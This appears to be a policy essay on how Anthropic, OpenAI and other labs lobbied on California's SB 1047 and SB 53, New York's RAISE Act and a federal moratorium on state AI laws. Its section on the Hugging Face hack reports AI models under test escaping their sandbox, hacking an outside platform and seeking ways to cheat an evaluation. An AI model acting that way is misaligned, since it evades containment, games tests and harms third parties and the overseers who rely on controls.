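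| No Frontier Model Division | Met, but an existing agency took over some of its work |
| Publication of a redacted SSP | Met, with full access for the Attorney General |
| No mention of perjury | Met |
| No rule on uniform prices for AI and computing | Met |
| "Full securing" instead of deletion | Partly met: the bill no longer named deletion or shutdown as remedies |
| No identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | Refused |
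| Narrower whistleblower protections | Mostly refused, with lighter duties for contractors |
| 15 days to report an incident | Refused: still 72 hours |

Anthropic was one of several sources of these changes. Calvin attributes the removal of the uniform-price rule to startups as well as larger companies, and the removal of the new agency to several parties who worried about bureaucracy. The change most closely tied to Anthropic limited the Attorney General's power to sue. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that, as Anthropic had suggested, the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

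The final text was stronger than that account implies. The July version would have let the state seek fines for any violation, but court orders only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat. The final version required harm or imminent risk for fines, but let the Attorney General ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, over any violation. Releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was itself a violation, so a court could have halted the release in the biological weapon example before anyone was hurt. Calvin points out that California courts grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury. That is a high standard, but a credible threat of mass casualties should meet it.

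The final bill was softer than Anthropic had asked in one respect. Anthropic would have let the state enforce the duty to publish an honest plan without waiting for harm to occur. Under the final bill, a developer that published no plan faced the large fines only if the omission caused harm or an imminent threat, and otherwise risked only an injunction. Legislators made other parts stricter, moving the first audits from 2028 to 2026 and letting the state set binding rules for auditors.

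### Anthropic's letter of August 21

Amodei signed the second letter himself. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's own proposal. Anthropic thought the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It said the burden looked feasible for companies like itself and that smaller companies would largely escape it.

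Anthropic thought that requiring developers to have a safety and security protocol (SSP) and be honest about it was a major improvement with very little downside. Some companies still had no such plan, and nothing prevented the others from misleading the public about theirs. Anthropic also welcomed the liability provisions, which it expected to push developers to invest in the science of reducing risk. But it thought honesty alone would not be enough, because a company could openly declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It also wanted a stronger incentive, such as liability, insurance requirements or private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes.

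Anthropic's remaining doubts were mostly about enforcement before any harm had occurred. Auditors would have to assess whether a developer had taken reasonable care, under rules set by a state agency, and Anthropic feared this might bring back prescriptive standards indirectly. It described the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions as "a vector for overreach". It repeated its complaints about the 72-hour deadline, customer checks and whistleblower protections, but thought officials could keep all these burdens manageable with good judgment.

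Anthropic was still worried about the injunctions, which were the closest thing in the bill to blocking power and so would do the most to stop a careless rival. Its unease about auditors is also hard to reconcile with the rewritten RSP of 2026, which recommended that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

Anthropic also argued that regulation was urgent, because serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, but that the methods for preventing it were changing too fast to write into law. For now it favored adaptable rules. It said prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft and cars, could make more sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". By Anthropic's estimates, dangerous models could arrive a year or more before the detailed rules for them, and in the meantime the public would depend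 on audits, lawsuits and the developers' own plans.

Although national security might in theory be a federal responsibility, Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time, so it did not think California could leave the matter to the federal government.

### OpenAI's letter of the same day

OpenAI (2024), by contrast, opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener, endorsing the aim of developing frontier AI safely but arguing that the federal government should do the regulating. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that every agency would be weaker if states competed for the same few specialists. He added that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

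OpenAI named three federal bills it supported. The Future of AI Innovation Act would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that worked on testing and guidance. The CREATE AI Act would widen access to AI research resources, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would train workers. As OpenAI described them, none would require developers to do anything before releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI also cited President Biden's executive order on AI and the voluntary commitments labs made to the White House. It did not describe a federal version of SB 1047 that it would accept.

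Senator Scott Wiener replied in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but said that it had not done so and that by OpenAI's reasoning California would never have passed its data privacy law. Wiener was nearly right about the letter. Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the Attorney General and a state board, but did not identify any safety duty as too heavy or badly designed.

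Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, put the lobbying test to Kwon by asking OpenAI to list the specific rules it would want to be legally bound by as long as its competitors were too. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* quotes the challenge and calls it generous, because OpenAI had said little about how AI should not be regulated, except that California should not do it.

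OpenAI's best argument for a federal law was that it would reach developers that do no business in California. It would also spare companies from conflicting state rules. But most of the serious American competitors were in California or sold there. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) pointed out that the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, so a developer could not escape it by moving its offices. The final bill also would not apply where federal law preempted it, and it required state guidance to be consistent with the US AI Safety Institute's. OpenAI could have supported the bill as a stopgap while lobbying for a national replacement.

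OpenAI reasonably doubted that the state had the expertise to enforce the bill, but the remedy would have been a federal regulator with penalties, which OpenAI did not propose. It did not argue that the bill's content was irrelevant to the danger. On cost, it predicted that people and companies would leave the state, but it did not estimate what compliance would cost. Saunders and Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI employees, recalled that the company had issued a similar warning about the European Union's AI Act and that no exodus followed.

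A lab that wanted common restraint could have written OpenAI's letter if it expected Congress to pass binding rules soon. Without a binding federal proposal, the letter is easier to explain, at least in 2024, as an attempt to avoid new duties. The federal bills of 2026 gave OpenAI another chance to show which rules it would accept.

### Google, Meta and Elon Musk

Google, which owns DeepMind, objected to the bill's cost. It told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). DeepMind already had a voluntary framework much like an SSP, so Google's new costs would have come mainly from audits, liability and state oversight. Google's prediction about California's reputation does not show that these costs exceeded the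 benefit of binding every rival. DeepMind made its written case for industry-wide safeguards only in 2025, so Google was not contradicting that case in 2024.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would require companies to meet standards that did not exist and would put "unrealistic obligations" on providers of open-source models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The European Audiovisual Observatory quoted a passage in which he also warned of regulatory fragmentation.

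Like Anthropic, Meta thought the science of testing was too immature for fixed standards. Anthropic proposed a replacement for the standards, while Meta pointed to continued work between industry and governments on benchmarks. Meta's objection about open models concerns the burden on developers. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall them or control what others do with them. Legislators partly addressed this concern. The duty to build a shutdown ability covered only models under the developer's control, and after August nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning counted as a developer. Meta would still have had to take reasonable care that its original model did not enable a catastrophe. That is a serious burden on a company that gives its models away, but it is hard to see how a rule against catastrophic misuse could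 leave it out, since published weights can't be withdrawn after something goes wrong. Meta has relied less on the coordination defense than the other labs, so its opposition conflicts less with its other claims.

*SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* records that Elon Musk praised the bill. His AI company, xAI, would have had to comply once it trained a model above the thresholds, so the bill could have burdened his own business. Musk was also in a legal fight with OpenAI and may have enjoyed backing a bill the company opposed.

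The pattern of support for SB 1047 does not fit a simple story of regulatory capture. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter against the bill, as one would expect if it protected large companies. But the bill exempted nearly all startups, and most of the biggest labs (OpenAI, Google and Meta) fought it.

### Letters from people inside the labs

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that they had resigned from OpenAI because they lost trust that it would develop AI safely. They argued that most of what SB 1047 required was already in the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and others had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The bill would make developers show the public that they were keeping those commitments, and would hold them accountable if they weren't. Saunders and Kokotajlo thought the federal proposals OpenAI preferred were no substitute, because those proposals would neither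 protect whistleblowers nor prevent a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.

They also gave an example of why a voluntary plan might not be enough, alleging that GPT-4 was deployed in India in violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures. Kokotajlo described the incident to CalMatters, a California news outlet, in the article that The Markup published. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an OpenAI model early to a few thousand users there, without approval. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. If nobody knew of a covered model even in June 2024, this one was probably too small for the bill's main duties. But the whistleblower section also protected reports about smaller models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

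The narrower wording Anthropic requested for that section would have given new protection to employees who reported that the company was breaking its plan or lying about it, but not to those who warned that the plan itself was dangerously weak. If the state could not set standards for the plan, such a warning might have been the only way for officials to learn of the weakness.

On September 9, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that they thought it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. The signatories included Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling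 very capable AI, and xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele. They were a small, self-selected group, so the statement does not show what most lab staff thought. But some were in a good position to judge whether the tests were practical, and the current OpenAI employees among them were publicly disagreeing with their employer. Their statement is therefore useful evidence against the claim that the bill's basic duties were too burdensome.

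### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it would hold a large system to strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not anyone deployed it in a high-risk setting. He wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

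Newsom's reasons for the veto did not closely match either lab's letter. He objected to the bill's focus on large models, which Anthropic had counted in the bill's favor and OpenAI had not opposed. He rejected the core of OpenAI's argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. The veto message therefore does not show that the labs' lobbying caused the veto, but it doesn't rule this out, since a governor need not list every influence on a decision.

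Newsom's criticism of the size threshold raises a problem with the bill's coverage but has limited force against the coordination defense. That defense is about competitors at the frontier, and it is reasonable to look for them among the developers of the most expensive models. A regulator could have added smaller dangerous models later. Newsom instead convened a group of experts to design a new framework, and Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a disclosure rule.

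### How to read Anthropic's conduct

One could argue that Anthropic was the lab that made SB 1047 much weaker. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, so the bill was not close to failing when Anthropic intervened. Anthropic asked for no state standards and few penalties before harm, and got a good part of both. Some of its other requests protected things that any company would want to protect, such as its trade secrets and models. It had predicted that its changes could broaden support, but OpenAI opposed the amended bill six days after Wiener announced the amendments, and Newsom vetoed it.

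The more generous view is that Anthropic tried to make the bill passable. The Senate had passed it by a wide margin, but Governor Newsom could still veto it, and in May he had publicly warned lawmakers against overregulating. He may have been even less likely to sign a bill that created a new agency and threatened perjury charges. Senator Scott Wiener, who had no reason to wreck his own bill, told startup founders in July that he was open to dropping the agency. The Assembly passed the amended version by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office. Nobody can say how the July text would have fared in the same vote.

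The four conditions give a mixed result when applied to Anthropic's objections. Anthropic did not dispute the bill's coverage. Its objection to the content was sound for 2024, when even the developers did not know which safety practices worked, and it offered replacement text. Its objections on cost were mostly minor, and it soon called the burden feasible. Its position on enforceability was weak. Anthropic could have asked for flexible standards while supporting a strong state power to act against a reckless developer before a disaster. Instead, it wanted to limit that power to narrow cases, and it was still uneasy about the injunctions that stayed in the bill.

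Anthropic's response to the amended bill counts in its favor. It had promised support only if it got all the changes it requested, but after getting about half, it still concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Nidumolu notes in *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs* that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was one of Anthropic's backers, so Anthropic was breaking with an investor as well as with its main rival. A lab that only wanted to avoid regulation could more easily have joined OpenAI in calling for federal action. Saunders and Kokotajlo also contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, though they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested.

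Anthropic never asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. By its own account, serious misuse might be a year away, companies lacked the incentives to prevent it, Congress would probably act too late, and the bill would probably do more good than harm. Those beliefs make a strong case for signing, yet its letter gave him a list of pros and cons. Anthropic may have been protecting its influence with him or its relations with the rest of the industry. Either way, the letter is weaker evidence of sincerity than a plain endorsement would have been.

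Anthropic's best argument against state-set standards was also temporary, because it rested on the immaturity of safety science. Anthropic suggested that the science might mature enough in two to three years for prescriptive rules to make sense. Two years from its letter was August 2026, and three years will be August 2027.

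## Support for disclosure laws: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The experts whom Newsom convened after his veto published their final report in June 2025, recommending an approach they called "trust but verify". According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, their recommendations mostly mirrored the bill Newsom had vetoed but left out any serious discussion of legal liability. Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the report in July, Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI now support both laws. How much that support counts as evidence depends on what the laws require and when each lab began supporting them.

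### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used the same computing threshold but also set a minimum cost. SB 53's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach".

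A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects models from theft, but the law does not set a standard for any of these.

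Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Large developers must summarize their risk assessments in the report, while smaller ones need only cover basics such as the release date and intended uses. Every three months, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

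SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident count only if harm has occurred: unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes the deception rule as a world first.

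SB 53 protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees, but it protects reports of legal violations, not warnings about dangers that break no law. Late amendments narrowed who qualified under SB 53, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

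The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The law adds no liability for harm. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company just above the revenue threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion in sales.

### What legislators took out

SB 53 was stronger in the summer of 2025. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the changes legislators had made since the committee first approved the bill by 10 votes to 0. The main ones were:

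| | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Disclosed publicly | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Certain safety incidents | Reportable without actual harm | Reportable only after harm |
| Contractors | Protected as whistleblowers | Not protected |
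| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney General | Legislature, with advice from a state agency |

The working group had emphasized independent evaluation, so dropping the audits removed much of the verification from "trust but verify". The confidentiality of internal assessments also matters, because a model can be dangerous inside a company before anyone outside knows it exists.

The committee wrote that legislators made the changes "to address opposition concerns", but did not say who had asked for what. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying. A Politico headline that KQED linked to described the September amendments as made with "apparent input from OpenAI, others". The California Chamber of Commerce and two trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association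 (CCIA), thanked Wiener for changing the level of detail required in frameworks, so they had probably sought that change. None of these accounts identifies who asked legislators to drop the audits or cut the fine.

### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after the amendments and in the week of the final vote, becoming the first large AI company to support the bill. By then the bill was mild, but large business and technology groups still opposed it, and KQED reported that Anthropic's support might help convince Newsom. The endorsement could therefore still affect the outcome, and it offered Newsom more than the list of pros and cons Anthropic had given him a year earlier.

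Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but argued that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It acknowledged that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It said the law was still worth having because competition might otherwise tempt labs to cut back on safety and disclosure as their models grew more powerful. This argument applies the coordination defense on a small scale to disclosure.

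Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had done this kind of testing and disclosure while remaining profitable and growing fast, so other large companies could too. That answers the objection about cost well, but it also means Anthropic gave up very little by supporting the bill.

SB 53 also gave Anthropic much of what it had requested in 2024. The state would not set standards for safety plans, developers had 15 days to report most incidents, and whistleblower protections did not extend to contractors. But the bill left out liability, which Anthropic had offered in 2024 in exchange for fewer state powers. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though the bill relied almost entirely on honesty, which the company had told Newsom a year earlier would not be enough on its own.

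Anthropic did want improvements. It worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, asked for more detail about developers' tests and safeguards, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. It had become more open to wider coverage since 2024, when it wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold but not lower it. It did not ask for the audits to be restored, or for larger fines or liability.

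### OpenAI's letter and the trade associations

OpenAI made its main proposal in an August 11, 2025 letter to Newsom from Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for AI models, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to both. Lehane argued that the proposal would prevent duplication and that federal agencies could run sensitive national security tests that a state could not. He also asked for exemptions for smaller developers.

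The proposal would have removed most of the state law's force, though avoiding duplication is a reasonable aim. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of the letter, says that the European code mostly gives information to regulators and customers, while SB 53 makes developers publish it. It adds that agreements with the federal testing center are often voluntary and limited to specific tests. A careless rival could therefore have met a binding state rule by signing a voluntary agreement. OpenAI also wrote that the European code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. If so, complying with California's requirements would have added little to its costs.

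Lehane also warned that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit from burdens on their American competitors. This is a gap in coverage, but exempting American companies that sign other agreements would not close it. SB 53 as passed has a much narrower provision, which lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if that rule is at least as strict.

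The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company lobbied against the bill. Support after the signing is weak evidence because it cannot affect whether the bill becomes law.

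The committee lists neither Google nor Meta as a supporter or opponent. Both belong to CCIA, which, along with TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The three groups criticized the $500 million threshold because small companies can also build dangerous models, and cited China's DeepSeek as an example. Their criticism was reasonable, and the governor's working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. But SB 53 still requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and publish basic information.

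The groups also wanted weaker enforcement. They called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalize it. They objected even to confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, partly because hackers might steal them. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* describes a post in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some California bills might unconstitutionally restrict trade between states.

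### New York's stronger bill

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that would pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). SB 53 never had such a rule. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

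Even if no harm had occurred, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court for an injunction. In the earlier example of a poorly safeguarded model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the state could have sought both a fine and a court order blocking the release. The final version of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, allowed fines only after harm or when a threat was imminent, so New York's bill was stronger on this point.

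The ban covered a company's internal use of a model, except use for training, development or evaluation. A developer could still race to train a model, but could not lawfully deploy a dangerous one. The bill therefore met the "relevant content" condition if the danger comes from using or releasing unsafe models, but not if it comes from the speed of development.

### Anthropic's objections

After the bill passed, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote publicly that the company had given feedback on it and still had concerns. He thought that some key definitions were too broad or unclear, and that the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short and would lead to unnecessary reports. He also worried that a lab might not get a chance to correct a deficient safety plan before enforcement began, and that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations,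 which he called a real risk to smaller companies.

Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill and later became the target of an industry-funded campaign, called parts of this misleading. He replied that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing, and that courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Financial companies already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and the first report could be short. He thought a right to correct violations would leave the law with almost no force.

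Bores had the better argument about small companies, since the text excluded them and tied fines to the severity of the violation. Clark's objection to the definitions was stronger. A "safety incident" could include a model autonomously doing something its user had not requested, which happens often with AI agents. But the text counted this only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which would rule out most trivial cases. The right to correct a violation is also awkward for a lab that makes the coordination defense, because a careless rival could release a model under a deficient plan and fix the plan only when the state noticed.

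Clark wrote that state proposals should focus narrowly on transparency and not be overly prescriptive, and that ideally one rule would cover the whole country. He did not single out the release ban, but by that standard no state should have passed it, however well drafted. He could still have wanted a federal law that let the government block releases, so Anthropic's later federal proposals are a better test of whether the company objected to the power itself or only to states having it.

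### Hochul's rewrite

Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the entire RAISE Act with text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it in the new year. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. The table is based on the legislative texts and on Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

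| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
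| Whistleblower section | No | Yes | No |
| Regulator can add reporting duties | No | No | Yes |

Cooley also lists outside audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions that the amendments removed, but the text legislators passed in June contained neither.

New York's sponsors won some improvements on California's law. They kept the 72-hour deadline and obtained a new office in the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules. Companies must describe in detail how they "handle" risks, whereas Hochul had proposed that they describe how they "approach" them. Bores argued that this proved SB 53 was a first step, not the ceiling that some in the industry had claimed it was.

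The change from computing costs to revenue weakened the law's coverage. Route Fifty points out that the original test would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue, as well as Chinese developers, whose revenues are generally lower. The amendments also removed a provision that counted distilled models, which are trained to imitate a more powerful model, as frontier models if their computing cost more than $5 million. A lab that fears less careful rivals copying its work should have wanted to keep both provisions.

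Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that tech and AI lobbyists negotiated the move towards SB 53 by arguing that companies needed uniform state rules. It does not name the companies they worked for. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the alignment as a way to reduce the patchwork of state laws.

Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. By then Hochul and the legislators had agreed to remove the release ban, so the labs' support is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted the ban. But the law kept the 72-hour deadline that Clark had criticized, so Anthropic did accept a rule it had disliked.

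Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may also have unintentionally helped weaken New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 was meant to fill a gap in California, where no stronger bill was available, but Hochul used it as the model for weakening a stronger bill that New York legislators had already passed. She might have done the same without Anthropic's support for SB 53, but a safety-minded lab's approval makes it easier to present a mild law as sufficient.

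### The Hugging Face hack

A real incident soon tested SB 53's reporting rules. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they were looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. Days later, Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts.

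*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials concluded OpenAI's hack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Amendments in September 2025 had narrowed the definitions of some types of incident to require actual harm, so the earlier text might have required a report.

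New York's original bill would probably have required a report within 72 hours. Its definition of a safety incident included autonomous behavior that no user had requested and the critical failure of technical controls, if either showed an increased risk of critical harm. Clark had called this definition too broad. It might have produced some unnecessary reports, but the narrower definition in SB 53 did not cover an AI system breaking out of a lab and attacking another company.

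On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The legislative session was nearly over, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether legislators could act in time.

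The request went beyond disclosure and would have applied before a model's release. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A lab that has accepted such burdens and believes in common restraint should want its rivals to bear them, so the request fits the coordination defense. It also fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if the new duties eventually applied to more companies, they could create a "moat" against smaller developers, but that the protections might still be necessary.

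OpenAI's account of its record was less convincing. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the company has supported, without mentioning that its support came after the signing. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings over the bill, found a similar statement in August "a little funny". Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI and co-wrote the paper on cooperation between AI companies, criticized the industry more broadly. The Next Web quotes him as writing that companies "can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails".

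Lehane admitted that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. In September 2026 it endorsed four more California bills, including one to set standards for AI auditors, after the legislature had passed them but before Newsom decided whether to sign. It also supported independent audits in the frontier safety legislation Massachusetts was considering. Because legislators had removed audits from SB 53, OpenAI's support for audits is better evidence of a change of mind than praise for SB 53.

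### How much the endorsements are worth

The strongest objection to giving labs credit for supporting SB 53 is that a company gives up little by backing a legal duty to do what it already does. The law's own supporters describe it this way. Wiener's office said that it "codifies these voluntary commitments", and Anthropic said much the same. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes any developer train more slowly, and since New York amended the RAISE Act, neither law forbids the release of a dangerous model.

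Making a voluntary practice a legal duty still has some value. Before 2026, a large American developer could decline to write a safety plan or quietly ignore the one it had. SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a plan and lets the state fine it for breaking the plan or lying about it. This gives rivals and the public more reliable information about what each company is doing, which any stricter agreement between labs would need.

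SB 53 does less to prevent backsliding than Anthropic suggested. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Five months after Anthropic warned that competition might lead labs to dial back their safety programs, it rewrote its own RSP and dropped the implied promise to pause even if other labs did not, citing competition as one reason. SB 53 allows that kind of change, and because it punishes companies for breaking their own plans, it may even encourage them to promise less.

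Supporting the law did Anthropic some political harm. In October 2025, David Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", Pietsch reported. Anthropic nevertheless supported the RAISE Act two months later, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. A company that cared only about its standing in Washington would have had good reason to keep quiet. But OpenAI also supported the act that day, so the political harm cannot have been severe enough to rule out support.

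The exemptions for smaller companies also make simple regulatory capture an unlikely explanation. According to Lawfare, Amodei has cited both laws as examples of how to spare companies that are unlikely to build frontier models. However, under a revenue threshold, a well-funded company with a frontier model but few sales also avoids the main duties. The original New York test, which was based on training spending, would have protected ordinary startups without leaving that gap.

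Anthropic has the better record on SB 53 because it supported the bill while the outcome was still open and OpenAI did not. The RAISE Act was a harder test because the version both chambers had already passed banned the release of dangerous models, with an exemption for small companies. Anthropic responded with a list of objections, some of them poor, and the version both labs supported at the signing did not include the ban.

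## The 2025 moratorium and the fight over state laws

In the spring of 2025, while legislators in California and New York were still working on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing such laws. They failed, but the Trump administration and its allies have since looked for other ways to preempt state law. Preemption is a sharper test of the coordination defense than a single bill, because a lab can oppose a bill over a bad definition or a short deadline, but if it supports preemption it also has to explain what should replace the rules it wants to remove.

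### Removing rules or replacing them

A lab that makes the coordination defense should prefer a strong federal law to a collection of state laws, and state laws to no law at all. A federal law covers every developer in the country under one set of rules. State laws leave gaps, but a few large states can still bind most American competitors. With no law, the race that the lab says it wants to escape continues.

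Almost any company can say it prefers one national rule to fifty state ones. A lab's position on a moratorium with no federal replacement is more revealing, because the lab has to choose between state laws and no law. It can't defend such a moratorium by citing the flaws of one bill, since the moratorium also blocks good bills, including ones nobody has written yet.

A sincere lab might still support a freeze if it thought the freeze would push Congress to act. In the earlier payoff table, a lab gets 3 from joint restraint and 1 from a race, so it should prefer whichever policy is more likely to end the race. Suppose the states and Congress together have a 40% chance of binding every serious competitor. Under a freeze only Congress can act, so the lab should accept one only if it expects Congress alone to have a better than 40% chance. That seems unlikely, because companies that face many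 state laws have a reason to bargain for a national one, and they lose that reason once Congress has frozen the state laws without asking for anything in return.

### The moratorium in Congress

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax cuts and spending. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have barred states from enforcing most laws that limited AI or automated decision-making. It would have spared laws that made AI easier to adopt and laws of general application, such as ordinary fraud law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the moratorium would have replaced all other state AI laws with "essentially nothing". It would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53 and New York from enforcing the RAISE Act until 2035.

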